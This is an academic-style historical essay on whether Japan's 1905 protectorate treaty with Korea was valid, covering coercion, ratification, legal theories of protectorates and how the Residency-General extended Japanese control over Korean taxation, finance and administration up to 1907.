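Sakamoto accepts that the rule against coercing representatives already existed in 1905, but doubts that it fits this case neatly. Itō's warning to Gojong on 15 November was about what would happen to Korea, so in Senga's terms it resembled a threat of war. But, as the jurist Taoka Ryōichi objected in 1942, a state can feel a threat only through the people who act for it, so "coercion of the state" just means frightening its ruler or envoys with harm to their country. A draft convention on treaties that American scholars published at Harvard in 1935 took the conventional view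 that an ultimatum did not count as personal coercion. Its example of personal coercion was Napoleon's threat to try Ferdinand VII of Spain for treason unless he gave up his throne.

Members of the Commission saw the same difficulty in 1963. Milan Bartoš observed that coercing a representative could also amount to coercing the state, and Alfred Verdross thought the two were hard to tell apart when one side had only threatened armed force. Bartoš's point fits the events of 17 November well. Japan was threatening Korea while confronting eight men in a palace late at night, with its gendarmes in the building. Lankov points out that Gojong had more reason than most rulers to feel personally threatened, because Japanese agents had murdered his wife ten years earlier.

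If Itō talked of killing Han, or if gendarmes dragged Han from the room, the treaty was void even by the standards Japanese professors taught at the time. The official Japanese record alone does not prove that either happened, since it describes harsh words and an armed escort but no threat to anyone's life. However, Itō's side wrote that record, and there are credible accounts of the seal that conflict with it. The case for personal coercion therefore looks stronger than Sakamoto allows, though it is not certain.

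### The missing ratification

The argument that the 1905 treaty was void because it was never ratified applies whether or not anyone was threatened. A head of state ratifies a treaty by formally confirming, usually after the negotiators have signed, that the state accepts it. In 1992 Yi Tae-jin, a historian at Seoul National University who looked after the royal archives, announced that the treaty had neither Gojong's signature nor the seal of state, both of which a Korean edict of 1894 required on a ratification. The international lawyer Baek Chung-hyun argued that any treaty restricting a country's sovereignty needed ratification, and that the lack of it voided the 1904 protocol, the adviser agreement, the 1905 treaty, the 1907 agreement and the annexation treaty.

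The historian Unno Fukuju, who judged the 1905 treaty "unfair but valid", replied that states also make agreements that need no ratification. He cited a Japanese foreign ministry guide to treaty procedure that recognised this class of agreement. The 1905 treaty does not mention ratification, and states only that the two signatories were "duly authorized by their governments". Unno also pointed out that Korea's official gazette printed the whole text on 16 December 1905.

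Totsuka has a good answer to the guide, which set out Japan's own practice in 1936 and cannot show what international law required in 1905. He examined the textbooks in use in Japan at the time of the treaty and found twenty-one that treated ratification as necessary and none that took the opposite view. One was by Kurachi Tetsukichi, who became head of the foreign ministry's political bureau in 1910. Another was a translation of the English jurist William Hall, who wrote that usage required express ratification "in the absence of special agreement to the contrary". The treaty does not mention ratification, so under Hall's rule Japan would have to show that Korea had agreed to dispense with it.

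Hall allowed an exception for agreements that an official's post empowered him to make. Unno's supporters might argue that this exception covers Pak, especially since ministers had concluded the agreements of 1904 and April 1905 under their own seals. But those agreements were themselves products of the Japanese occupation, and a foreign minister's ordinary powers can hardly include giving away control of his country's foreign relations. Gojong had also told Itō on 15 November that the cabinet would need his approval.

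Sakamoto argues that those who claim the treaty is void must show that Korean law required ratification for this particular agreement and that no later Korean act made up for its absence. The treaty's publication in the gazette is the most obvious such act, but it is weak evidence of the emperor's assent because the government that published it was already under Japanese control.

In July 1907, two Korean newspapers reported that the cabinet had asked Gojong to put his seal on the 1905 treaty and that he had refused. If the reports were true, Korea's ministers still considered the treaty incomplete twenty months after they had accepted it. Sakamoto could not find this request in the Japanese documents, although they do record a request for Gojong's seal on the edict of abdication.

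### Defects of form

Critics also object to the document itself. Before negotiating, an envoy normally showed his full powers, written proof that his government had authorised him to conclude a treaty. According to an essay in *One Hundred Years after Japan's Forced Annexation of Korea*, a collection that argues that the annexation was illegal, Japan's foreign minister refused to begin talks in January 1885 because the Korean envoy had forgotten his papers. But in 1993 the head of the Japanese foreign ministry's treaty bureau admitted to the Diet that nobody had found Hayashi's full powers for 1905. He maintained that the cabinet's decision of 27 October and his standing as minister had given Hayashi enough authority.

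That is a reasonable defence of Hayashi, since nobody doubts that Tokyo wanted him to sign. But it does not apply to Pak, whose emperor had not clearly told him to sign.

The Korean version in Seoul has a blank space where the title should be. Totsuka takes this as a sign that it remained a draft, and Yi goes further, arguing that Japan fabricated the treaty. The missing title proves little by itself, because an untitled document can bind a state. The seal matters much more. If Pak sent for it, the formal objections are only about missing paperwork. If Japanese officials took it and stamped the page themselves, then Korea did not complete the treaty, and the objection to its form is also an objection to coercion.

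Historians also disagree about why Japan used the form of an "agreement" (*kyōyaku*) rather than a full treaty. Kajimura Hideki thought Japan had prepared a treaty and fell back on the lesser form when it could not get the emperor's seal. Unno believed that Japan foresaw this difficulty and chose from the start a form that would not need the emperor's express approval. Although Unno accepted the treaty as valid, his explanation is more damaging to Japan because it implies that Japan expected Gojong to refuse and planned accordingly.

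In 1994 Unno wrote that Totsuka's argument from the 1963 report seemed to leave no room for controversy, but by 1995 he had withdrawn his support. Totsuka attributes the change to the dominant view among Japanese historians, but he is Unno's opponent and is guessing at Unno's motives.

### What follows for the treaty of 1910

Terauchi signed the annexation treaty for Japan as Resident-General, a post created by the 1905 treaty. If the earlier treaty was void, as Totsuka argues, neither the post nor the authority Itō used to force Gojong from the throne had any legal basis. Gojong would then have remained the lawful ruler, and a treaty made without him could not have ceded his country. Totsuka adds that the Resident-General directed the Korean prime minister who signed for Korea, so one man in effect represented both parties.

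This last objection could make the 1910 treaty void even if the 1905 treaty was valid. Japan would still have been making a treaty with a government whose foreign relations it controlled, even if it controlled them lawfully. A defender of the annexation could answer that Sunjong's government still existed and could give its own consent, whatever had happened in 1905. Other governments had also accepted the result. According to the British jurist Lord McNair, Japan consulted Britain about the annexation treaty and Britain did not object, but foreign acceptance is poor evidence that Korea consented.

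### "Already null and void"

Japan and South Korea had to deal with these treaties when they established diplomatic relations in 1965. South Korea proposed a clause confirming that all treaties between the two empires up to 22 August 1910 were null and void, but Japan would not accept that they had been void from the beginning. The negotiators settled the matter with the word "already". Article II of the Treaty on Basic Relations confirms that the old treaties are "already" null and void, but does not give the date they became void.

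Each government then gave its own parliament an interpretation of Article II that its members would welcome. A senior Japanese diplomat said that the word "already" showed that the treaties had once been valid. Foreign Minister Shiina Etsusaburō dated the end of the annexation treaty to 15 August 1948, when South Korea proclaimed its independence. He added that the earlier agreements had lapsed when their own conditions were met or when the annexation took effect. South Korea's foreign minister, Yi Tong-wŏn, said that Article II confirmed that all the treaties and agreements had been void from the start because they were products of Japanese aggression.

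Prime Minister Satō Eisaku went further and told the Diet that since these were treaties, the two sides must have made them freely and as equals. Sakamoto says that this assumes what is in dispute. He agrees with the lawyer Ishimoto Yasuo that the explanations contradicted each other because the negotiators had deliberately chosen a formula that each side could read in its own way.

The ambiguity was useful to Japan, which could treat what it owed as a matter of property claims if its rule over Korea had been lawful. Koreans would have a stronger case for compensation if that rule had been unlawful from the start. The question came up again in 1991, when Japan opened talks with North Korea, which argued that Japan had imposed the treaties by force and that they had never been valid.

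In October 1995 Prime Minister Murayama Tomiichi accepted that Japan bore political and moral responsibility, but told the Diet that the annexation treaty had been legally concluded and valid in the circumstances of its time. In August 2010, to mark the centenary of the annexation, Prime Minister Kan Naoto apologized for colonial rule imposed on Koreans "against their will". He did not say whether the treaties had been valid, and the South Korean government continued to hold that the annexation treaty had been void from the beginning.

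## What a protectorate meant in international law

Even if the 1905 treaty was valid, it left unclear how much power Japan had gained inside Korea. The text never calls Korea a protected state. Yamamoto (1991), in *日本における植民地統治思想の展開(I)*, a history of Japanese ideas about colonial rule, notes that Japan openly claimed a right to guide, protect and control Korea only in its agreements with Britain and Russia, in August and September 1905. To work out what Japan could now do in Korea, officials had to turn to legal definitions of a protectorate, on which lawyers disagreed.

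### How a protectorate differed from similar arrangements

Strong states had always protected weak ones, but European lawyers of the 1890s regarded the protectorate as a new institution that had grown out of colonial expansion. *Controversy on protectorate* (Nishi, Toyoda and colleagues, 2022) lists six books on the subject from 1891 to 1896, five of them from 1896.

The earliest account was by the German jurist Paul Heilborn, who used German legal theory's distinction between legal capacity and the ability to act. Legal capacity is being able to hold rights, and the ability to act is being able to exercise them oneself. For example, a child who inherits a house owns it, but a guardian has to sell it for him. According to Heilborn, a protected state kept its legal capacity but lost some or all of its ability to act towards other states. The protector could negotiate for the protected state,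 in that state's name.

Heilborn compared the protector to a guardian, and protected states to people too young or too old to manage their affairs. The Ionian Islands were his example of a young state, and Tunis and Annam (in modern Vietnam) were his examples of old ones. Nishi and colleagues point out that the comparison leaves out the limits of family law, which requires a guardian to act in the ward's interest and lets a court step in if he abuses his power. Heilborn's protector answered to nobody, because Heilborn derived its power from an agreement between two states and treated that power as the protector's own right.

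His definition separates a protectorate from vassalage, in which the weaker country has no legal capacity and its overlord makes treaties in its own name. Korea's old tie to China does not fit this description well. In the early 1870s the Chinese foreign office told the American minister in Beijing that Korea was a dependency but managed its own diplomacy. According to Koketsu's *Japanese Diplomacy and the Sino-Korean Suzerain-Vassal Relationship*, a legal adviser to the Japanese government compared the tie to Egypt's relationship with Turkey shortly before the war of 1894.

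A state that guarantees another's independence promises to defend it, as Japan promised Korea in 1904, but gains no right to run the other state's diplomacy. A military occupation depends on the presence of troops and needs no agreement. A colony belongs to the state that rules it and has no sovereignty.

Japanese writers often blurred these distinctions. In *대한제국의 보호국화와 '속국' 담론의 역설*, Kim Jong-hak (2026) found that some jurists and a foreign ministry committee described Korea as a "subordinate state", an old term for a tributary. They used the term loosely to mean a country whose sovereignty ranked below Japan's.

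### Powers granted and powers implied

The 1905 treaty gave Japan control of Korea's foreign relations, responsibility for Koreans abroad and a veto over new treaties. Two clauses in the text published by "The World and Japan" Database could also extend Japan's authority into domestic government. In Article II, Japan undertook to see that Korea carried out its existing treaties with other powers. Those treaties covered trade and the treatment of foreigners inside Korea, so Japan could argue that it needed authority over the customs officers, magistrates and policemen who applied them. Article III allowed the Residents, Japan's local representatives, to perform "such duties as may be necessary" to carry out the agreement.

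Read narrowly, these clauses let Japan intervene only where a foreign treaty was at stake, but on a wide reading almost any failure of Korean administration could qualify, since a corrupt court or a weak police force might one day harm a foreigner. Korea had also promised in 1904 to adopt Japan's advice on administration, and Article IV kept that promise in force. The promise gave Japan a better legal basis for domestic reform than the 1905 treaty did, but still left Korean officials to carry out the reforms.

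Even foreign relations were open to dispute. When Russia sent a consul-general, Georgii Planson, to Seoul after the war, he needed an exequatur, the document by which a host state accepts a consul. Russia and Japan disagreed over whether the Korean or the Japanese emperor should issue it. Under Heilborn's definition, Japan could have handled the matter on Korea's behalf, but Korea would still have been the state that accepted him. *을사보호조약의 효력을 둘러싼 논쟁* (Song, 2026) describes Japan's worry that the disagreement might show that other states did not recognise the 1905 treaty. Both governments sounded out the other powers.

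### Egypt and Tunisia as models

In March 1904 the Japanese foreign ministry set up a committee to study protectorates around the world. Within two months Akiyama Masanosuke, a specialist in international law, gave it a report recommending British rule in Egypt and French rule in Tunisia as models. *Transimperial Genealogies of Korea as a Protectorate* (Mizutani 2019) shows that the government tried the Egyptian model first. In Egypt a British financial adviser sat in the cabinet, and ministers could make no financial decisions without his approval. Megata told the British representative in Seoul that Japan was following this example. One of his subordinates translated parts of *England in Egypt*, by the former British official Alfred Milner, for the staff.

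However, Korea's adviser agreement, which Japan had modelled on British practice in Egypt, did not let Japan remove officials who ignored advice. In January 1884 the British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, had ordered that Egyptian ministers and governors who did not follow British advice should lose their posts. The journalist Katō Fusazō complained in 1905 that the Japanese government had taken the word "advice" too literally, when in Egypt it meant orders.

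Tachi Sakutarō, a law professor at Tokyo Imperial University who sat on the committee, objected instead that Britain had no treaty defining its position in Egypt. Its success there also seemed to depend on the skill of a few experienced men, above all Lord Cromer, its chief representative. Tachi cited Milner, who had called the arrangement "a veiled Protectorate of uncertain extent and indefinite duration" and complained that its informality made Britain's task much harder. Tachi wanted treaties that other states would recognise, and he found an example in Tunisia.

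In May 1881 France imposed the Treaty of Bardo on Tunisia, which gave France control of Tunisia's foreign relations but implicitly left the bey, the local ruler, sovereign in domestic affairs. In June 1883 the La Marsa Convention obliged him to make any reforms that France considered necessary. By Tachi's count, Frenchmen came to hold seven of the nine seats in the Tunisian cabinet. The historian Arai Shin'ichi has found close similarities between these two treaties and Japan's agreements with Korea.

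The Tunisian case is strong evidence against a wide reading of the 1905 treaty. If control of foreign relations had included control of domestic government, France would not have needed the second treaty. Japan also had to obtain a second agreement, in July 1907, that required Korea to follow the Resident-General's directions on administrative reform. Tachi submitted his report between April and July 1905, so Japanese officials knew before they signed the first treaty that France had used a second one to enlarge its powers. That does not prove that they meant to do the same, and Kim Jong-hak finds that Japan had no coherent plan or timetable for the protectorate.

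### Ariga's four kinds of protectorate

In September 1906 Ariga Nagao, who had defended the 1905 treaty against Rey, published *On Protectorate*, a book of more than 400 pages. He had bought much of the European literature on the subject in France in the 1890s, when the French were arguing about their expedition to Madagascar. He sorted protectorates into four kinds by how they had arisen and how much sovereignty the weaker country had.

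| Kind | Position of the protected country | Role of the protector | Ariga's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple protection | Sovereign, and exercises its own powers | Promises military help | San Marino, Monaco, Montenegro, Afghanistan, Cuba |
| Guardian protectorate | Sovereign, but unable to exercise all its powers | Defends it, conducts its diplomacy and exercises part of its sovereignty | Tunis, Egypt, Madagascar, Annam, Cambodia, Tahiti, the Ionian Islands, the Transvaal |
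| Vassal state | Has a ruler and a people, but no separate sovereignty | Governs it in any way it chooses | Native states under British India |
| Tribal territory | Not a state | Establishes control over land that no state owns | The African interior |

Ariga classed Korea as a guardian protectorate, which he described as a country that lay on an important international route but refused to open itself to trade or could not meet the responsibilities that trade brought. The power with the greatest interest in the country therefore exercised part of the country's sovereignty on its behalf, with its consent. The protected country had to hand over its diplomacy but did not necessarily lose control of its domestic government. Ariga also hoped that European experience would help Japan guide Korea's legislation, courts and administration, so he expected Japanese influence to extend well beyond foreign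 affairs.

He argued that this influence was limited by Japan's ethical duty to put Korea's interests first and make the country rich and strong as quickly as possible, and by the need for a treaty basis for Japan's powers. But he allowed long usage to take the place of a treaty. This made the second limit much weaker, because a protector that exercised a power for long enough without permission could eventually claim it as a right.

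Ariga was troubled by Japan's repeated promises to respect Korean independence, and asked whether a state may lie. He resolved this by arguing that Korea remained independent in relation to other states and was dependent only on Japan. This argument is hard to accept, because other states now had to deal with Korea through Tokyo.

### Tachi's objections

Tachi answered in a series of articles between October 1906 and February 1907, arguing that Ariga had mixed law with politics. He said legal categories could not be based on a state's reasons for taking another under its protection, because those reasons are complicated and treaties and official papers seldom reveal them. Tachi followed Heilborn in defining a protectorate as a restriction on the protected state's ability to act in international relations. He recognised only two kinds. In the first, the protected state still dealt directly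 with other governments. In the second, which included Korea, the protector represented it.

Tachi was blunter than Ariga about independence. He held that a state was either independent or not, and that Korea was not. In his view, the treaty of 1905 had overridden Japan's earlier guarantees because a later treaty prevails over an earlier one. Nishi and colleagues suggest that Heilborn's theory allowed a subtler defence, though Tachi never stated it. On this defence, Japan first had to establish Korea as an independent legal person, free of China, because only such a person could sign away its ability to act.

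Tachi also rejected Ariga's account of Japan's purpose. He wrote that Japan had taken control to protect itself, because a poor and weak Korea might cause disorder in East Asia. Japan had therefore taken on no duty to lead Korea into the society of nations. In his view, the law of protectorates did not prevent Japan from cutting Korea off further from other countries if Japan's interests urgently required it.

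Tachi was more honest about Japan's motives, and his criticism of Ariga's method is convincing, but his conclusion goes too far even by his own standards. He thought lawyers should look at the text of the treaty, and the 1905 text set a condition for the treaty's end and gave the imperial house a guarantee. These limits do not depend on any theory about Japan's motives.

### Independence or absorption

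Ariga thought a guardian protectorate ought to end when the protected state could exercise its own sovereignty. Tachi defined a protectorate as a restriction on a state's ability to act. Such a restriction could last indefinitely, and the protector could replace it with something stricter.

Ariga moved much closer to Tachi's position after Tachi criticized him. In January 1907 he wrote that if Korea resisted and Japan had to conquer it, Japan would have the right to reduce it to a vassal state. Korea would then have no sovereignty, and Japan could govern it as it liked. The ethical duty in Ariga's theory therefore protected Korea only as long as Koreans accepted Japanese control, and Japan would decide when resistance had gone too far.

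The precedents were not encouraging either. France had annexed Madagascar in 1896, although the Ionian Islands had left British protection in 1864 to join Greece. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Japan and Korea* (1905), published a month before the treaty, warned that protectorates offered the protector "temptations, opportunities, and pretexts" to absorb the protected state. Yamamoto concludes that Ariga and Tachi together laid the theoretical basis for annexation, and indeed neither thought that a Korean objection could stop Japan.

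### Did legal language win acceptance for Japan?

Dudden (2005), in *Japan's Colonization of Korea*, argues that every step Japan took against Korean sovereignty was legal in the terms the great powers then used. According to the University of Pittsburgh's summary of her argument, Itō and his allies were among the first East Asians to master Western diplomatic and legal language, and they used it to undermine China's old position in Korea and then Korea's claim to independence. Dudden also describes how colonial policy, a new university subject under Nitobe Inazō, gave words such as "protectorate" and "annexation" academic authority in Japan.

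Japanese officials and scholars chose such words carefully. Ariga wrote that politicians muddled through difficult questions, and that scholars therefore had to supply them with reasons fit to put before the world. In 1909 the diplomat Kurachi Tetsukichi, who drafted the cabinet's policy on annexation, wanted a term that made clear Korea would disappear as a state but did not sound too harsh. He chose *heigō*, which was not yet in general use. *The Japanese Annexation of Korea 1910* (Lone, 1991) adds that Japan imitated Britain's discreet control of Egypt partly to keep foreign sympathy.

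But Egypt is also the best evidence that a state could control another country without a formal legal title. Britain did so for more than thirty years before it declared a protectorate in 1914. Milner complained that the lack of a title was inconvenient, but Britain did not lose Egypt because of it. In October 1905 the Japanese cabinet was likewise ready to proclaim a protectorate over Korea without a signed treaty, and it had already secured its position through bargains with other powers. Rey, who also had legal training, argued that the treaty was void, but his argument did not restore Korea's control of its foreign relations.

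Japan would therefore probably have succeeded through power and bargains alone. Legal language made its control easier to defend and gave other governments a respectable reason to accept it. Dudden's argument is more convincing about how Japan justified its rule than about why it succeeded.

### Korea in 1906 and in 1908

In 1906 Korea was a protectorate under either jurist's definition, because Japan represented it abroad but it still had its own government. Japan's control of the treasury, the customs and the telegraph went beyond what a protectorate required, but most of that control came from separate agreements.

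By the end of 1908, after the 1907 agreement and the disbandment of the army, whether Korea was still a protectorate depended on the definition. Neither change mattered to Tachi, because he defined a protectorate by its position towards other states, which had not changed since 1905. A country could lose its whole domestic government and still meet his definition. Under Ariga's test, which is more useful here, a guardian exercised part of the protected state's sovereignty, and by 1908 Japan controlled most of Korea's. Koreans were also fighting Japanese troops, and Ariga would have allowed Japan to reduce Korea to a vassal in that situation.

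In December 1908 the *Keijō Shimbun*, a Seoul newspaper that Lone cites, remarked that Japanese arriving in Korea saw no difference between a protectorate and a colony. The paper wanted annexation, so it had reason to play down the difference. Yang argues in *Seeing the Russo-Japanese War through the Japanese media* that newspapers in Japan had also left the distinction vague, which made it easier for them to support annexation when it came.

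Cheon argues in *Japan's view of the 'Protectorate stage' after the 1905 Convention* that historians have too often equated protected states with colonies. In 1908 Korea still had its own courts and prisons, and in law it was still a state. That status gave Koreans little protection from the Residency-General, but it meant that Japan could not yet treat Korea as its own territory and that Sunjong still had sovereignty that he could cede.

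## The Resident-General's mandate and its first widening

Itō took up his post in Seoul in March 1906. Six months later Korea's county magistrates lost the right to collect taxes, a change that had nothing to do with foreign relations. The 1905 treaty said little about domestic government, so whether Itō had authority over it depends on how one reads a few phrases in the treaty.

The two governments signed the treaty only in Japanese and Korean, so the English translations bound neither of them. The translation in "The World and Japan" Database says that the Resident-General is in Seoul "primarily" for diplomatic affairs, and the one in *Directory and Chronicle 1909* (1909) has "chiefly". Both favour Japan. The Japanese word is *moppara*, an ambiguous term that Itō had offered Yi Wan-yong in place of a promise not to interfere in internal administration. According to the glossary of JACAR,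 Japan's own official archive, the Japanese phrase means that the Resident-General was to handle only diplomatic matters. This reading is modern, but it fits the negotiations better, since "chiefly" would have given Yi almost nothing he had asked for.

Even on this narrow reading, the phrase limited only the Resident-General's office. Article IV kept in force Korea's 1904 promise to adopt Japanese advice on administration, so the Japanese government could still invoke it, and its representative in Seoul was an obvious person to deliver that advice. This argument is inferred from comparing the agreements, and there is no sign that Itō relied on it. A Korean lawyer could have replied that an official sent to Seoul only for diplomacy could not also deliver advice on other matters. That objection would have kept Itō out of domestic affairs, but it would not have stopped Megata or any other adviser.

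Article III also gave the Resident-General the right of "private and personal audience" with the emperor. In November 1905 Gojong had put Itō off by pleading illness, but doing so now would deny him a treaty right. The article set no limit on what Itō could raise in an audience.

### The missing end condition

The treaty was to last until it was "recognized that Korea has attained national strength", according to the English text that Japan's legation gave to Washington, reproduced by the Office of the Historian. The clause does not specify who would recognise this or how strength would be measured, and it provides no review date or arbiter. The communications agreement of April 1905 had at least included a test, a surplus in Korea's finances.

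Japan cannot have meant for Korea alone to decide when it was strong enough for the protectorate to end, since Gojong could then have ended it immediately. Other governments might have decided, but Korea could not lawfully ask them to, because Article II barred it from any international act except through the Japanese government. That left the decision to Japan, which had the least reason to find Korea strong.

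Japan also had a large influence on how strong Korea became. The Korean government spent 2.4 million yen on its army in 1905, or 26 per cent of its expenditure. The 1907 budget, prepared after more than two years of Megata's advice, gave the army 1.5 million yen, or 11 per cent. The treaty did not specify which kind of strength counted, so Japan could let the Korean army shrink without breaching it. Japanese officials could argue that a strong country needs revenue and schools as well as soldiers, and the 1907 budget did spend more on education.

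### The Residency-General

JACAR's *Signing the second Korea-Japan Agreement* (1905) covers Imperial Ordinance No. 240, which established the Residency-General and its branches. Detailed rules followed on 20 December 1905. According to JACAR's glossary, they included a clause that allowed the Resident-General to act on matters other than diplomacy. Japan therefore first widened the mandate less than five weeks after the treaty, through its own regulation, to which Korea was not a party. Although such a regulation could direct Japanese officials, it could not add to the powers that Korea had granted, so for anything more Japan still needed an older agreement or the cooperation of Korean ministers.

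The letter of appointment in JACAR's *Ito Hirobumi took office as the first Resident General in Korea* (1906) dates from the same month. Under the rules, Itō answered directly to the Japanese emperor, although the treaty had placed Korea's external relations under the foreign ministry in Tokyo. Before leaving Japan, he told the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, that the Resident-General was in one respect "a leader and adviser" who had to improve Korea's administration.

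The new office's responsibilities extended beyond diplomacy. JACAR lists four departments: general affairs; foreign affairs; police; and agriculture, commerce and industry. The office also ran the postal and telegraph offices, a railway bureau and a legal office. The Resident-General also took control of the Japanese whom Korea had already hired, including advisers who might still have contracts with Korean ministries.

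Thirteen branch offices called Residencies, one of them in Seoul, took over the work of the Japanese consulates. Most were in ports, from Busan in the south-east to Sinuiju on the Chinese border, but one was inland at Daegu. In an emergency, according to JACAR, a Resident could ask the local Japanese commander for troops. He could also have Korean local officials carry out administrative work that was necessary to fulfil a treaty, and he usually decided whether the work met that condition. This gave him power over domestic government, since he could instruct Korean officials without going through the ministry in Seoul.

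The Residency-General also dealt directly with ministries that had no part in diplomacy. By July 1906, a question about county boundaries had become ordinary business between it and Korea's interior ministry. That month the newspaper *Hwangsŏng Sinmun* reported that the Residency-General had written to the ministry to ask when the county office on the island of Ulleungdo had opened and which islands the county governed. The ministry replied, and Nagashima Hiroki discusses the exchange in an article on how "diplomacy" between Japan and Korea turned into internal administration. Shimane Prefecture, which published the article, has an interest in a dispute over which islands the ministry meant, but that dispute does not affect the evidence that the two offices dealt with each other directly.

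Itō's authority over the garrison army was the most contested part of his position, and the opposition came from other Japanese. In 1904 Saitō Rikisaburō, the army's first chief of staff, had written that civil officers could not fully control Korea and that diplomats there should serve under a military commander. Itō insisted that the commander should serve under a civilian. The rules let him, as a civilian, order the garrison army to act when public order required it.

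At first Itō used this authority mainly to restrain the army. The number of Kempeitai branch stations fell from 56 to 32. In August 1906 the death penalty was removed from the army's regulations, and Koreans could again hold public meetings if they gave notice. Itō warned the garrison's soldiers that every foreign legation would be watching them, and he was particularly worried about protests from Britain and the United States. The wider mandate made Japanese rule milder for a time, but Koreans had no right to this milder treatment, and Itō could still deploy the troops.

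### The reform council

On 13 March 1906 Itō met the Korean cabinet for the first session of the Council for the Improvement of Government, a body that the treaty does not mention. He told the ministers that Japanese troops would have to stay for the time being, but that he hoped a stronger Korean police force, with Japanese officers in it, would gradually take over keeping order. The council then met regularly. Itō used it to set out the changes he wanted, and he and the Japanese advisers pressed the ministers to carry out the reforms they had promised.

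The council could not make law, so the ministers had to issue each measure as the Korean government. This suited Itō because the reforms then appeared under Korean names. The ministers had always depended on the emperor, who could dismiss them at will, but they now also met regularly with Itō, whose wishes were at least as hard to ignore.

Korea was soon passing laws on many subjects on Japanese advice. It issued two mining laws in July 1906. A law of March 1907 let the agriculture minister lease out uncultivated state land for up to ten years, and then sell it or give it to lessees who had developed it. In October 1906, Itō and three Korean ministers signed an agreement on the forests along the Yalu River. The two governments were to contribute 600,000 yen each and share the profits equally. Megata justified the arrangement by reporting that Korea's finances were too weak for it to develop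 the forests alone. The agreement was formally between two states, and so arguably diplomacy, but it dealt with the use of Korea's own timber.

### How Japan took over tax collection

Taxation is the best example of how advice turned into control. The adviser agreement of August 1904, in "The World and Japan" Database, had given Megata the right to be consulted on all financial matters. He was well qualified. According to the National Diet Library's *MEGATA Tanetaro*, he had become director-general of the Tax Bureau in Japan's finance ministry in 1894 and had developed the Japanese tax system after the war with China. But he advised only the ministry in Seoul, while county magistrates collected the taxes.

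Early in 1905 the advisers disagreed about how to reach the counties. Megata wanted to begin with finance by sending men from Japan's finance ministry who had a military background. Maruyama Shigetoshi, the police adviser, thought this was "putting the cart before the horse". He wanted to set up the police first and attach tax work to them. Japan could not afford to do either properly. In the summer of 1905 it sent financial officials to the provinces, but only about 50 policemen to each, fewer than half the number Maruyama's group had wanted.

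The next step concerned the handling of taxes after collection. The Dai-Ichi Bank was already the Korean government's central treasury, and the post offices, which Japan had run since April 1905, helped its branches receive and pay out public funds. A magistrate could still assess and collect a farmer's land tax, which gave him the opportunity to keep some of the proceeds, but the money he handed over passed through Japanese institutions.

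In September 1906 the Korean government issued rules called the System for Tax Officials, which appointed revenue officers to collect taxes and excluded county magistrates from the work. Itō told a group of Japanese judicial officers that in finance "we will formally use the names of Koreans in carrying out the work", but Japanese would actually be in charge. He expected the same in the courts and the police.

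The magistrates no longer collected taxes, but they still had constables and held trials in the counties. The financial advisers expected them to resist and asked the police advisers for escorts whenever tax money or their own staff had to travel. The plan to enlarge the police in 1907 provided more men for revenue and finance offices in 130 places, because officials feared that handling money was too dangerous where there was no governor with a police detachment. Maruyama had been right that tax collection would need police. Whether or not anyone had intended it, control of one function was creating a practical need for control of another, and the magistrates' trials would be the next function to come under control.

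In 1907 Megata also became head of the Residency-General's Finance Audit Agency. According to JACAR, the agency had five departments, one of which handled national taxes, local finance, and the taxes on salt and fisheries. He now both advised the Korean government on its taxes and supervised them for the Resident-General. Korean ministers who complained to the Residency-General about his advice would be complaining to an office in which he was a senior official.

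The takeover did not produce money quickly. Officials expected 6.4 million yen in taxes for 1906, about four-fifths of it from the land tax, but more than two-fifths of the land tax was still unpaid at the end of the year. Japanese officials blamed corruption, poverty and violent resistance. The new collectors had worked for only about four months of that year, so the arrears are better evidence of how difficult the change was than of how well the new system would work later.

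Officially, Korea had reformed its own tax system, following advice it had promised to adopt. There was also a reasonable case for the change, since Koreans had suffered under magistrates who could tax, arrest and judge them. But Itō's own description of the method makes it hard to defend as advice, because it implies that the Korean government only lent its name to the decision.

### The loans and who controlled them

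Taxes alone could not pay for the reforms. In March 1907 Korea's public debt stood at 11.5 million yen. This included the three loans of 1905 and a 5 million yen debt for "new enterprises", at 6.5 per cent interest, dating from March 1906, the month Itō arrived. The 5 million was apparently the first half of the 10 million yen loan from the Industrial Bank of Japan. After the lender's 10 per cent discount, Korea received only 4.5 million yen, which made the effective interest rate about 7.2 per cent a year. Interest on the whole debt came to some 735,000 yen a year, nearly 8 per cent of the ordinary revenue in the 1907 budget.

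The lender ran little risk because Japan already controlled the customs that secured the loan, and they yielded 2.4 million yen in 1906 instead of the expected 850,000. The customs had kept separate accounts until 1907, when their revenue first entered the Korean budget.

Korean ministers signed for the money, but they had to deal with Japanese officials at almost every later stage. The Dai-Ichi Bank held the government's funds. Any spending required Megata's counsel because it was a financial matter, and by 1907 his audit agency also had sections for the treasury, the public debt, the budget and the inspection of accounts. A July 1906 contract between the Korean government and the Dai-Ichi Bank gave the Resident-General a formal power of his own over banknotes, which neither the treaty nor the ordinance had mentioned. The bank now needed his approval, as well as the Korean finance minister's,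 for the design and denominations of its notes.

With the loans and the higher revenue, the government planned to spend almost 14 million yen in 1907, against about 8 million the year before. The money went on officials' salaries, roads, courts, police and public buildings. The school programme received 500,000 yen, and the construction of a new hospital in Seoul received 280,000. Korea got public works and services for its debt, but had little say in which came first. The debt also gave Japan a creditor's reason to supervise Korean finances for years, since the loan of March 1906 was not due for final repayment until 1916.

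### Where Korean obstruction worked

Korean officials rarely refused Japanese advice outright. They had more success with delay, especially when Japan needed something only they could supply. The mining laws of July 1906 were meant to sort out overlapping concessions, some of which Gojong had granted without telling his cabinet. To apply the laws, officials needed a list of the mines that belonged to the imperial household. The household did not produce one until 17 November, after repeated protests from Itō, and for those four months nobody could settle a claim to a mine. The list included mines that Japanese, American and European concession-holders also claimed, and the state had to survey the American and European claims at its own expense. Japanese officials suspected laziness or worse. The delay suited Gojong, whose private income depended partly on such concessions.

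Reorganisation could limit a Japanese adviser's power as effectively as delay. In March 1905, a month after Maruyama became police adviser, the Korean government moved control of the provincial police to a new bureau in the interior ministry, which left him attached to an agency with authority only over Seoul. The Japanese did not move his headquarters to the ministry until October 1906.

These successes did not last, because Japan could usually give an uncooperative official's job to someone else, which is how the magistrates lost their tax powers. The emperor was harder to replace. In July 1906 the Residency-General tried to "purify" the court, as it put it, by clearing the palace of the fortune-tellers, fixers and political agents who, it complained, were draining the treasury and plotting with foreigners. Even the Residency-General's admirers conceded that this had only limited success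 while Gojong reigned. Itō could bring Gojong's ministers to the council table, but Gojong still chose whom he trusted, and in the spring of 1907 he was preparing, without Itō's knowledge, to send envoys to Europe.

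## Recognition by other states and Korea's failed appeals

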